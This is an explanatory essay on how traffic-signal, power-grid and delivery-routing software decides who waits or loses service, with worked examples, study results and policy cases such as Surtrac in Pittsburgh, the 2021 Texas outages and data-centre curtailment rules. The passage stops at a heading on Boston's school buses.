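Max-pressure control gives the green to the road with the highest pressure, which is the rate at which cars can leave on green multiplied by the difference between the queue at the junction and the queue beyond it. Where traffic splits after the junction, the queue beyond is an average weighted by how many drivers turn each way. Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the main road with 2 queueing beyond the junction, and 3 are waiting on the side road with none beyond. If cars can leave at half a car per second, the main road's pressure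 is 0.5 × (12 − 2) = 5 and the side road's is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the main road gets the green.

In light traffic, the main-road queue soon shrinks and the side road gets its turn. At rush hour, cars may join the main-road queue as fast as the green releases them. The side road then needs 11 cars before its pressure exceeds the main road's, which takes about three and a half minutes at its usual rate of arrivals. If no more cars arrive on the side road, the three drivers wait until the rush ends. Varaiya proved that his rule keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal plan could. That guarantee is valuable for a city, but it doesn't limit how long a particular driver waits.

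A rule that rewards throughput, the number of cars that get through, can be even harsher on the side road. Serving the three side-road cars takes 6 seconds of green plus 10 seconds of changeovers. In those 16 seconds, eight cars could have left the main road. As long as the main road has a queue, switching means five fewer cars get through, whether the side-road cars have waited ten seconds or ten minutes.

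Software that minimises total delay may still keep side-road drivers waiting. Holding 12 main-road cars for 16 seconds adds 192 car-seconds of delay, while holding three side-road cars for another 16 seconds adds only 48. This comparison leaves out the minutes the three drivers have already waited. To protect them, the operator has to set a maximum red time or give long waits extra weight.

Max-pressure control is used mostly in research and trials. It is attractive because each junction needs only local queue lengths, but a city that adopted it without a limit on waiting times would risk long waits on side streets.

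### Surtrac and the people its cameras missed

These calculations give no weight to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb who has not pressed a button and whom no sensor detects, even if the operator's published objective mentions all road users. If the crossing signal appears in every cycle, the pedestrian still gets a turn, but their presence does not make it come sooner.

In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed Surtrac, an adaptive signal-control system, at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood. A computer at each junction used cameras to detect approaching vehicles, grouped them, and scheduled when each group would go through. It revised the schedule every second and sent neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way.

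The researchers tested the system by driving the twelve busiest routes in March 2012, under the old timings, and again in June with Surtrac running. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* reports that travel time fell by 26 per cent and waiting time by 41 per cent, although traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June. Travel time improved most at midday, by 33 per cent, and least in the evening, by 18 per cent. Some routes got slower at some times of day, generally those that the old peak-hour plans had favoured.

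These gains are large, but the system's developers measured them themselves, from inside cars. Popular Science reported that people walking and cycling noticed longer waits at corners, and Mobility Lab, a transport research group, described pedestrians as stranded at signals set for cars. Neither gives a measured wait, so it is unknown how much longer people waited. Popular Science attributed the longer waits to cameras trained on vehicles. Stephen Smith, who led the project, said that the scheduling method could handle pedestrians just as well, and that the difficulty was detecting them accurately.

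Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes how the developers responded. At the city's request, they developed an upgrade for the network, which had grown to 50 junctions. Engineers first ran it in shadow mode at many of them, so that it calculated timings without controlling the lights. From a preliminary analysis, they expected it to increase pedestrians' walk-signal time by 20 to 70 per cent, though a longer walk signal isn't quite the same as a shorter wait.

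Surtrac may never have become the citywide system that officials had planned. In *Pittsburgh expanding system of 'smart' traffic lights to ease congestion*, Bauder (2018) reported that the city would add more than 150 smart signals within two years. By March 2020, a highway-district official was saying that adaptive signals might need to be reexamined on streets where many people walk or cycle, according to minutes from the regional planning commission (SPC, 2020). Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) still described a plan to put Surtrac at nearly 150 junctions.

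In October 2022 the Canadian company Miovision bought Rapid Flow, the firm that Surtrac's developers had founded. Miovision now says Surtrac accounts for all modes of travel. Also in October 2022, *City of Pittsburgh* (Thompson-Graves, 2022), a consultant's presentation, listed an "Advanced Multimodal Adaptive Signal System" among the city's upcoming purchases.

*Evaluating variations of advanced multimodal signal control strategies for urban corridors* (Knezevic, Vukojevic and Stevanovic, 2026) also did not include Surtrac among the options it tested for Second Avenue as part of the city's $28.8 million signal programme. An undated inventory, Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, lists the university's agreement to run Surtrac for the city as "existing". It is unclear whether the original junctions still use Surtrac.

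Knezevic and colleagues' own results suggest that the East Liberty complaints weren't specific to one product. They simulated five junctions under several kinds of control. In peak periods, signals that responded to detected vehicles worked best for cars and buses, while fixed timing worked best for pedestrians. A fixed plan gives pedestrians a regular turn, whereas a responsive signal may delay or shorten that turn when cars also need the time.

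### Putting pedestrians in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the software learns the timing rule instead of using one that engineers wrote. It tries out timings in a simulator and receives a number called a reward after each decision. Its objective is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and it adjusts itself to do so.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learning systems that control several junctions and found that only two included pedestrians in the reward. The most common reward was based on the length of vehicle queues alone. All but one of the papers named a traffic simulator as the test environment, so this research is still largely about simulated streets.

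Zhang and colleagues, who work at the University of Melbourne, built a controller with a different reward:

*reward = −(w₁ × people in delayed vehicles + w₂ × pedestrians waiting)*

Both weights are set to 1. A vehicle is considered delayed when it moves at less than 5 km/h, and everyone inside it counts. At the example junction, 12 drivers on the main road outnumber three on the side road. If ten pedestrians are also waiting to cross the main road, they and the side-road drivers outnumber the main-road drivers 13 to 12.

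The controller plans the next two phases at three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. It chooses one total duration of between 30 and 70 seconds for all three, then divides the green time separately at each. These choices can be combined in about 4.8 million ways. The controller's neural network has a separate output for each choice rather than for each combination, so it only has to estimate 188 values.

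They tested it in seven simulated scenarios, including rush hour and school opening times, with 20 runs of each. It had the lowest total delay, counted in person-seconds, in all seven. Its lead over the best rival that wasn't a variant of the same design ranged from about 3 per cent, when the road was almost full, to about 20 per cent in the scenario without pedestrians. The off-peak results show how the delay was shared:

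| Controller (off-peak scenario) | Delay per traveller (s) | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing from Webster's formula | 138 | 166 | 317 |
| CMRM, a rival learning method | 126 | 156 | 46 |
| MAA2C, another rival | 99 | 113 | 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 87 | 98 | 77 |

Pedestrians did far better than under a fixed plan calculated from vehicle counts alone. But in each of the six scenarios with pedestrians, at least one other method gave them a shorter average wait. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because people in vehicles greatly outnumber people on foot. When the software counts everyone equally, the larger group usually gets priority.

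When the researchers removed the separate outputs from their network, total delay rose, but pedestrians waited less in all three scenarios tested. In the rush hour, an average of 74 pedestrians were waiting at any moment under the full version, compared with 61 under the reduced one. The full version was better at optimising the same objective, but it made pedestrians, the smaller group, worse off. I think this is a good controller for a city that wants to minimise total delay per person, but "equity" overstates what it achieves. An operator who wanted pedestrians to wait less could raise w₂ above 1 or set a maximum wait.

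### A fairer version of the standard rule

Riehl and colleagues tried to make SCOOT and SCATS fairer without replacing them. In the standard rule, the extra green for the busier road is λ × D, where D is the difference in degree of saturation and λ is a tuning factor. Their first change subtracts a penalty for waiting on the other road:

*extra green = λ × [α × D − (1 − α) × P], with P = e^N − 1*

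N is the total time that cars on the worst-affected opposing approach have waited, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Because the penalty is exponential, long waits count for much more than short ones. At the example junction, D is 0.5 and λ is 10, so the standard rule gives the main road 5 more seconds. With α at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3, the main road gains 1 second. With a penalty of 0.6, the result is negative, and the main road's green time does not change.

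The published rule never takes green time away from the busier road, so waiting drivers can prevent a further loss of green time but can't recover what they have already lost. The formula also needs N in some scaled unit, because if N were in seconds, a total wait of 10 would make P about 22,000, and almost any waiting car would block the increase whatever the value of α.

The second change helps a driver who has just missed a green. If the remaining wait exceeds a threshold, the software ends the current green a few seconds early and gives those seconds to the driver's road. In the next cycle, it returns the seconds to the road that lost them and allows no further interruption at that junction.

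Riehl and colleagues tested each change separately in a simulation of Schorndorfer Strasse, a main road with five signalled junctions in Esslingen am Neckar, Germany. They calibrated the simulation to traffic on an afternoon in March 2024 and ran each controller 20 times. They measured fairness in four ways, each tied to a school of thought: the Gini index of delays (egalitarian), the longest delay (Rawlsian), total travel time (utilitarian) and average delay (which they call Harsanyian).

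| Controller | Vehicles served | Gini index (0–100) | Longest delay (s) | Total travel time (h) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS reconstruction | 12,135 | 50.9 | 878 | 326 | 127 |
| With waiting-time penalty | 12,470 | 49.9 | 852 | 314 | 114 |
| With early end of green | 12,191 | 49.6 | 808 | 331 | 129 |
| Max-pressure | 10,438 | 57.7 | 1,247 | 329 | 145 |
| Fixed timing | 7,462 | 64.1 | 2,677 | 411 | 325 |

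In these figures, fairness involves no trade-off, since the waiting-time penalty improves all four measures and gets 2.8 per cent more vehicles through. Riehl and colleagues suggest that the software divides green time better because it has more information, which is plausible. But everyone can gain only if the original timings were wasteful. Once that waste is gone, any further help for the side roads has to make someone else wait longer.

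The fairness gains are also small. The longest delay is still over 14 minutes, and the 26-second improvement is much smaller than the variation between runs, which is typically about 300 seconds. Two of the four measures, total travel time and average delay, mostly reflect efficiency, so a controller that moves traffic faster tends to look fairer on both.

The comparison between main and side roads has a more serious problem. In the paper's main results, the penalty reduces the median delay on both, but the gap between them widens from 22 seconds to 31. In its detailed breakdown, the average delay rises on both, to 143 seconds on the main road and 144 on the side roads, and the gap narrows from 6 seconds to less than 2. An overall average of 114 seconds can't come from two groups that average 143 and 144. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the paper is weak evidence that the penalty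 helps side roads in particular.

The claim that signals can be made fairer with little loss of efficiency therefore rests on one simulated street, one afternoon's traffic and a reconstruction of software whose real code is secret. It is believable for small adjustments between drivers, but none of the four measures includes pedestrians, and the evidence on them is mixed. In Knezevic and colleagues' simulation, holding traffic at red for a slow walker added only a little to vehicle delay, as did stopping all traffic when enough pedestrians were waiting. The trade-off was larger in the Melbourne results, where CMRM had the shortest pedestrian waits in most scenarios but also some of the longest vehicle delays of any learning method. A field trial that timed both pedestrians and cars would be more useful than another simulation.

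### Buses and fire engines

Priority for buses and emergency vehicles makes the choice of weights explicit. In the London example, holding the green delayed other road users by a total of 144 person-seconds. If the bus has two passengers and each saves 50 seconds, the gain is 100 person-seconds. An operator that holds the green anyway is giving a bus passenger's time at least 1.44 times the weight of anyone else's. That may be reasonable, since a late bus also delays people at later stops, but it is a policy that somebody should be able to defend.

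Zhang and colleagues' reward favours full buses, while the system that Knezevic and colleagues simulated for Pittsburgh favours late ones. Under the Pittsburgh system, a nearly empty bus behind schedule can get a longer green, while a full bus running on time gets no extra time.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has tried bus priority. According to its *Connected Corridor Proof of Concept Project Final Report*, transit vehicles lost 73 per cent less time at red lights and their travel time fell by 15 per cent, without a significant burden on other vehicles or pedestrians. The agency was assessing its own project, and the system ran for only a limited period, but the result is encouraging because it comes from real streets rather than a simulator.

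Emergency vehicles get something closer to an unlimited weight, so a fire engine goes first however many drivers are waiting, although the amber still has to run before the lights change. In September 2026, Detroit began testing equipment that lets fire engines and ambulances communicate with traffic lights before they arrive (CBS News, *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders*, 2026; Ulcinaite, *When seconds count*, 2026). The operator must also decide which vehicles qualify, and which goes first when two approach the same junction from different roads.

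## How does grid software decide whose electricity is cut?

When electricity runs short, grid software mostly applies lists and thresholds that people set months or years earlier. The time available determines which ones apply. Relays in substations act in a fraction of a second, market software recalculates every few minutes, and utilities rotate outages over hours. Some utilities can also turn down thermostats and car chargers, ideally before anyone loses power.

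### Why supply and demand must match

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power stations and batteries have to supply almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step, at a speed that gives a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If customers draw more power than the machines receive from steam, gas or water, the difference comes out of their motion. They slow down, and the frequency falls. Before any plant responds, it falls at a rate of

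*normal frequency × missing power / (2 × H × capacity of the running generators)*

H is the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Suppose a grid has 60 GW of generators running, H is 4 seconds, and a fault disconnects 3 GW. The frequency starts to fall at (60 Hz × 3 GW) / (2 × 4 s × 60 GW) = 0.375 Hz per second. At that rate, it would drop from 60 to 59.3 Hz in under two seconds.

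Other plants and batteries normally detect the drop and stop it by raising their output within seconds. If they can't, generators begin to disconnect to avoid damage. Each disconnection worsens the shortage, and the whole grid can lose power.

### Automatic cuts

Under-frequency load shedding is the last defence against a grid collapse. A relay in a substation measures the grid's frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the frequency drops below a preset level. The breaker disconnects a feeder, a local line that may serve a few thousand customers. The relay does this without needing a person's approval or a signal from a central computer.

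In February 2021, relays in the Texas scheme were set to disconnect 5 per cent of demand if the grid's frequency fell to 59.3 Hz, another 10 per cent at 58.9 Hz and a further 10 per cent at 58.5 Hz. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, set those figures in its operating rules. Engineers can test such figures by simulating the sudden loss of large power plants. Each utility then chose which feeders to fit with the relays. A household on one of those feeders has in effect been among the first in line to lose power for years, probably without knowing it.

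### Dispatch

Economic dispatch sets how much each power station produces to minimise the total cost of generation, based on the prices that generators offer. The main constraints are that supply equals demand, no plant exceeds its limits and no line carries more than it safely can.

Suppose one plant can produce 100 MW at $30 per MWh and another 80 MW at $90, and demand is 150 MW. The software takes 100 MW from the cheaper plant and 50 MW from the other, at a cost of $7,500 an hour. If the line from the cheaper plant can carry only 80 MW, the software has to take 70 MW from the expensive one, and the cost rises to $8,700.

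If demand reaches 200 MW, the two plants together are 20 MW short, and no solution satisfies the constraints. Dispatch software therefore includes a penalty price for missing power, set high enough that the software uses every available plant before it leaves demand unmet. In Texas, the market price was capped at $9,000 per MWh in February 2021, and regulators have since lowered the cap to $5,000.

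Dispatch software shows the control room how large a power shortfall is and which part of the grid it affects, but it doesn't choose between a flat and a factory on the same street. When there is nothing left to dispatch, a person in the control room has to order cuts. The software applies market rules to generators' offers about every five minutes. The grid operator writes those rules, regulators approve them, and generators often submit their offers a day ahead.

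### Rotating outages

ERCOT orders a total number of megawatts to be cut and divides it among the utilities according to their share of demand. Each utility's control room then disconnects feeders on a list the utility drew up beforehand, usually with software that restores one group as it cuts the next. The list is subject to exemptions that regulators set or allowed for places such as hospitals.

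Great Britain's emergency code, which the government oversees, sorts most customers into 18 lettered groups and cuts each group's power in three-hour slots. Customers can look up their letter in advance.

The more feeders a utility exempts from rotation, the longer each remaining feeder is off. Suppose a utility serves 1,000 MW of demand. It exempts feeders carrying 300 MW because they supply critical sites such as hospitals, and another 250 MW because their automatic relays have to stay in reserve. That leaves 450 MW to rotate. If the utility is ordered to cut 150 MW, each remaining feeder is off a third of the time. If it is ordered to cut 400 MW, each is off almost 90 per cent of the time, which is close to a continuous blackout.

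### What an hour without power is worth

A utility could instead cut the customers who would lose least. Economists measure this loss with the value of lost load, usually in dollars per kWh.

Suppose three districts each use 60 MW, and the utility has to cut 90 MW for one hour. Each kWh cut costs $4 in the first district, $9 in the second and $20 in the third. The cheapest plan cuts all 60 MW from the first district and 30 MW from the second, at a cost of 60,000 × $4 + 30,000 × $9 = $510,000. Cutting 30 MW from each district would cost 30,000 × ($4 + $9 + $20) = $990,000.

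| Plan | Cut in $4 district (MW) | Cut in $9 district (MW) | Cut in $20 district (MW) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 60 | 30 | 0 | $510,000 |
| Least cost, but no district loses more than 45 MW | 45 | 45 | 0 | $585,000 |
| Least cost after multiplying the $4 figure by 2.5 | 30 | 60 | 0 | $660,000 |
| Equal cuts | 30 | 30 | 30 | $990,000 |

The table uses the original values to calculate every loss. The least-cost plan blacks out the $4 district completely and leaves the $20 district untouched. Keeping a quarter of the power on in every district adds $75,000, so a utility could avoid a complete blackout in any district at a modest cost. Equal cuts cost much more.

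Whether the $480,000 saved by the least-cost plan is a real saving depends on where the values came from. Researchers estimate them in several ways:

- They ask households how much they would pay to avoid an outage, or how much compensation they would want for accepting one.
- They ask businesses to add up lost sales, spoiled stock and idle wages.
- They divide a region's economic output by its electricity use, which is quick but crude.
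- They look at what customers already spend on protection, such as generators and batteries.

Estimates of the value of avoiding an outage vary widely. People usually ask for much more compensation to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid the same one. In 2024, Texas regulators adopted a value of $35 per kWh of unsupplied electricity for planning studies, seven times the $5 that the market price cap implies.

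All the methods that use payments also reflect income. A family living on $25,000 a year might offer $2 to avoid an evening without heating, and a family on $250,000 might offer $20, though both would be equally cold. An earlier version of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's calculator for US utilities included household income as an input. Least-cost software that used such numbers would shift cuts to poorer districts without anyone intending it. The utility could correct for income by weighting losses. In the example, multiplying the $4 district's losses by more than 2.25 would make the $9 district lose power first.

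A fixed value per kWh also gives the tenth hour of an outage the same cost as the first. In a long freeze, the least-cost plan would leave the district valued at $4 per kWh without power the whole time, even as pipes burst and the real cost of each additional hour rose.

Value of lost load has more influence on grid investment than on rotating outages, where utilities don't generally use it to rank neighbourhoods. If a stronger line would prevent 10,000 kWh of lost supply a year, the benefit is $40,000 in the district valued at $4 per kWh and $200,000 in the one valued at $20. A planner who follows those figures will strengthen the richer district's line first, and the poorer district will have more faults however outages are rotated.

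### Who lost power in Texas in February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at Texas power stations and gas wells while demand for heating was very high. The grid's frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, just above the level at which the automatic relays would have acted. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and generators would have begun to disconnect if it had stayed there for nine. ERCOT's staff stopped the fall by ordering utilities to cut demand.

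The order grew to 20,000 MW. It was the largest controlled load shedding in US history, according to a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards. The cuts were so large that many utilities ran out of feeders to rotate. Some also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. In a University of Houston survey, 69 per cent of respondents lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from exposure to cold.

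Studies disagree on whether poorer and minority neighbourhoods lost more.

*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compared satellite images of lights at night before and during the 2021 Texas blackout. It found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm of 2021 and its managed power outage* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used mobile-phone activity to infer which areas had power. It found that low-income and minority areas of Harris County, which includes Houston, had more extensive and longer outages.

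*The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* (Flores, McBrien and colleagues, 2022) reports more mixed results. Hourly outage records for each county showed more severe outages where more Hispanic residents lived, but no disparity by the study's socioeconomic or medical measures. In a separate online survey that did not represent the whole state, Black respondents were more likely to report outages of at least 24 hours.

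The scale of the data probably explains some of the disagreement. A county such as Harris has millions of people, and its average can hide a large gap between two neighbourhoods. The finer measures are indirect. An area can look dark from space because businesses closed or a branch brought down a line, rather than because a utility chose to cut its power.

The neighbourhood studies are reasonable evidence that the burden was unequal in some places, but much weaker evidence about why. Exemptions that take no account of race or income could still produce a gap if hospitals and other protected sites share feeders with better-off or whiter areas. Researchers would need the utilities' feeder lists and switching records to test that, and none of the three studies used them. A utility could settle much of the argument by publishing, after each emergency, how long it cut power to each neighbourhood.

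### Thermostats, chargers and solar panels

Remote control of household devices lets a utility reduce demand in smaller pieces. It can raise the settings on thousands of air conditioners by a few degrees instead of blacking out a street. If each thermostat saves 1 kW, 22,000 of them save 22 MW, about a quarter of the cut in the three-district example.

The utility writes the rules when it designs the programme, customers accept them when they enrol, and software sends the signal on the day. Regulators sometimes set a minimum supply. In Germany, network companies can temporarily limit power to newer car chargers and heat pumps when a local line is overloaded, but each device must still get at least 4.2 kW, and its owner pays lower network charges in return. In South Australia, rooftop panels can produce more power than the grid can handle on mild, sunny days, so since September 2020 the state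 has required new solar installations to be set up so that an authorised company can switch them off remotely.

The details of consent matter, as a 2022 case involving Xcel Energy, a utility in Colorado, shows. Customers who joined its AC Rewards programme received a $100 credit at the start and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could adjust their thermostats on hot days, though customers could normally change the temperature back. On 30 August, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit and a plant unexpectedly out of service, Xcel declared an energy emergency, and about 22,000 customers could not change their settings for hours. Some told the Denver television station KMGH that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

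Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary and that this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override an adjustment. Both points matter, and a warm house is usually better than a blackout. But after six years of working overrides, customers had good reason to think they would always have one. Losing that option changes what a customer is agreeing to, especially one who is ill. Xcel could have obtained much clearer consent by prominently stating the emergency rule and a maximum indoor temperature at enrolment.

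### Data centres or households first?

Data centres have made the order of power cuts a political question. A single site can use 260 MW, as much as 130,000 homes drawing 2 kW each. Many sites, unlike most households, have their own generators and can keep working when disconnected from the grid.

A least-cost rule that measures the value of lost load by what customers would pay to stay connected could cut off families before data centres. A data centre's owner would probably pay far more per kWh than a family, and some data centres run services that hospitals and emergency lines depend on.

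Texas has gone furthest towards cutting power to data centres first. *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, contains two powers. The first covers customers that connect directly to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. Their utility must have a protocol and equipment for disconnecting them during load shedding, with exemptions for critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities. The second covers new or expanded sites of more than 75 MW, a threshold that regulators may lower, if they have backup generators able to meet at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy in the market, it may have the utility order such a site to run its generators or use less power.

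The second power allows, but doesn't require, ERCOT to turn to data centres before it starts rotating outages among households. Neither power applies to most sites that were already connected. An older state rule, *Section 25.200*, also required ERCOT to direct "non-discriminatory" load shedding, which could mean equal cuts for everyone or equal treatment only for customers in similar positions.

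In an early case, the Public Utility Commission of Texas ruled on 23 July 2026 on a 260 MW data centre beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. It should get an hour's notice when practicable, and it can't be paid for these cuts. The site's developer and future operator had argued that switching off everything was disproportionate, because an earlier data centre at the same wind farm already had to shut down in an emergency. The commissioners answered that leaving the second site running would defeat the purpose of freeing the wind farm's output for the grid.

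The Public Utility Commission of Texas's *16 TAC §25.205* now sets out the procedure for other data centres that want to connect beside existing power plants. In September 2026, the commission adopted connection standards for large customers more generally, after dropping a non-refundable fee from its earlier draft. The governor had ordered a pause on new data-centre connections in August while the state audited a queue of 474 GW (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Most of that queue may never be built, but its size helps to explain why it became urgent to decide whose electricity is cut first.

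PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., tried to set a similar priority and mostly failed. Under the plan in its January 2026 board letter, new large customers that brought no new generation would face cuts before PJM called on its emergency demand-response programme, in which customers agree in advance to use less. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* describes a later version that would have registered new customers of 50 MW or more. From June 2027, those without their own supply could have lost power early in a shortage, with compensation. The National Law Review put the capacity shortfall PJM was trying to fill at about 60 GW.

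In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, saying that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision leaves the question largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). PJM also has no authority to order an individual retail customer to use less electricity. In its May 2026 presentation, PJM made the local utility responsible for being able to disconnect the site.

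Other authorities deal with the issue before a data centre connects. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told network companies to consider whether an applicant could bring its own generation or reduce its use on request. In June 2026 FERC ordered US grid operators to provide transmission service for flexible large customers, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, so its objection to PJM's plan was not to flexibility itself.

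Flexibility may make the choice less stark. Some computing can wait or move elsewhere, and Utility Dive cites modelling from Boston University in which AI data centres could vary their use by between 18 and 55 per cent of their average consumption and still meet their service targets. Those are model results, and a site's owner may be less willing on the day. (Data centres can also disconnect themselves without being asked, as nearly 3.9 GW did on 22 July 2026, according to PJM's November 2026 notice.)

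Emerald AI, a company whose software passes utilities' requests to data centres, describes contracts in which the utility agrees to a maximum cut, a minimum notice period and a limit on how often it can request one. The data centre sets firm minimums to protect its most important work. Xcel's customers would have benefited from similar terms, but households can't negotiate their own contracts with a utility, so a regulator would have to do it for them.

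The case for cutting data centres first is strong where they have tested backup power and knew the terms before they connected. It is weaker for older sites that paid for the same service as everyone else, and for sites whose failure would interrupt emergency services. A rule based on how well each customer can operate without grid power would separate these cases better than one that treats all data centres alike.

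### What AI does in the control room

Most of the systems described so far do not need AI. A relay compares a measurement with a threshold, and dispatch software solves an optimisation problem with decades-old methods. In 2026, AI mostly supplies forecasts and advice to the people and programs that make the decisions.

Forecasts have the clearest effect. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on weather and demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told journalists that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can throw off the demand forecast by about 100 MW, and that buying emergency power to cover the gap can cost up to $100,000 an hour. A 100 MW gap is larger than the whole shortfall in the three-district example. If an AI forecast underestimates demand on a freezing night, too few plants may be ready by morning. A person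 would still order the outages, but the forecast would have helped make them necessary.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that could give control-room staff real-time recommendations during critical moments. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for more such tools. The programme covers grid operations, real-time support for operators, and faster studies of new connections.

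Official guidance keeps people in charge. In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC treated AI tools as support for trained operators, not as replacements. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) similarly describe AI as an analytical assistant in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, written for Idaho National Laboratory, and ask utilities to sort possible uses by the severity of the consequences before choosing safeguards. Under this approach, people still order load shedding, decide which sites are exempt and take responsibility for restoring power.

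That division may not last. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), an independent review for the British government, recommends moving to AI-enabled operation, with clear governance as systems become more autonomous. Santee Cooper plans to use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes on their own. Wilson said that people would remain accountable, but the utility declined to say which processes the agents would carry out.

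Keeping a person in charge is also less useful if nobody can later find out what the software contributed. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is one person's assessment, but New York's regulator was worried enough to order utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. After a blackout, an engineer can check a relay's setting against the frequency record. To check an AI recommendation, the engineer would need the utility to have saved the data the system received, the model version and the operator's response. Without those records, an investigator could find out who ordered the cut but not whether the forecast or advice behind it was sound.

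## Who bears the costs of what logistics software decides?

Much of the burden of logistics software's decisions falls on people who can't change the plan, such as drivers, warehouse workers and residents along a route. Logistics software may make a new plan every day, unlike grid software, which mostly applies lists drawn up long in advance. But it considers only the burdens the operator has included in its objective, and an operator has little reason to include those that fall on others.

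### Planning the routes

A delivery firm has a depot, some vans and a list of customers. The vehicle-routing problem is to decide which van visits which customers, and in what order. A typical objective is to minimise

*a × kilometres driven + b × vans used + c × minutes late*

The weights a, b and c convert everything into money. Suppose a van costs $80 a day and the firm prices lateness at $0.50 a minute. If the distance stays the same, the software will allow up to 160 extra minutes of lateness, spread over any number of customers, to save one van.

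The constraints rule out plans that are impossible or illegal. No van may carry more than its capacity. Many customers accept deliveries only within a time window. Drivers may work only a certain number of hours, and US rules generally limit a lorry driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift.

Finding the best plan is hard because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of stops. One van with 10 stops has about 3.6 million possible orders, and one with 20 stops has more than two billion billion. Clever methods avoid checking every plan but can still take too long. In *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time*, Mai (2026) proved that an exact method can solve the basic problem, with capacity as the only constraint, in a time that roughly doubles with each added customer. Under earlier guarantees that held for loads and costs of any size, the time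 nearly tripled. Even with doubling, 100 customers would need at least 10³⁰ steps in the worst case, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

Real routing problems are usually easier than the worst case, but exact methods still fail on large ones. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) report in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* that researchers have proved which solution is best for 61 of 100 standard test problems with between 100 and 1,000 customers. For 100 new problems with up to 10,000 customers, they published good solutions and invited teams to beat them. The teams submitted 1,932 improvements in 30 days, but the largest total gain on any problem was 0.42 per cent.

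Firms therefore use approximate methods and probably lose little by doing so. Choosing what to minimise can matter far more than cutting distance by another half per cent.

### A cost that nobody entered

Suppose a driver earns a flat fee for a route, and the firm pays $1 per kilometre for the van. The shortest route brings the driver to a shop 45 minutes before it opens. The wait is unpaid, so it costs the driver $12 if that time is worth $16 an hour. The route also runs down a residential street before dawn, and the residents would want $6 in total to put up with the noise.

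| Route | Firm's cost | Driver's wait | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shortest | $40 | $12 | $6 | $58 |
| B: visits the shop later | $46 | $0 | $6 | $52 |
| C: visits the shop later and avoids the street | $50 | $0 | $0 | $50 |

Software that minimises the firm's cost picks A, the most expensive route overall. If the firm had to pay more than $8 an hour for waiting, the software would switch to B. It would choose C only if noise were also counted as a cost, or if the city banned vans from the street at that hour.

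The plan includes the shop's opening time as a constraint because the shop can turn the van away. The driver receives the route on a phone and can refuse it only by giving up the fee. The residents may never learn that a route exists.

In April 2016, Bloomberg reporters mapped Amazon's first same-day delivery zones and found that they left out mostly Black areas, to varying degrees, in six US cities. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a zone. In Boston, the service covered nearly every neighbourhood except Roxbury, a largely Black area in the middle of the city. Amazon said it did not consider race, only factors such as the number of Prime subscribers nearby and the distance to a warehouse. That may well be true, but both factors can differ between Black and white neighbourhoods because of segregation. Within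 weeks, after politicians complained, Amazon promised to extend the service to the excluded areas in Boston, New York and Chicago.

### Boston's school buses

Boston's school district had a more ambitious plan and tried from the outset to account for the interests of disadvantaged families. The plan still set off one of the best-documented revolts against planning software.

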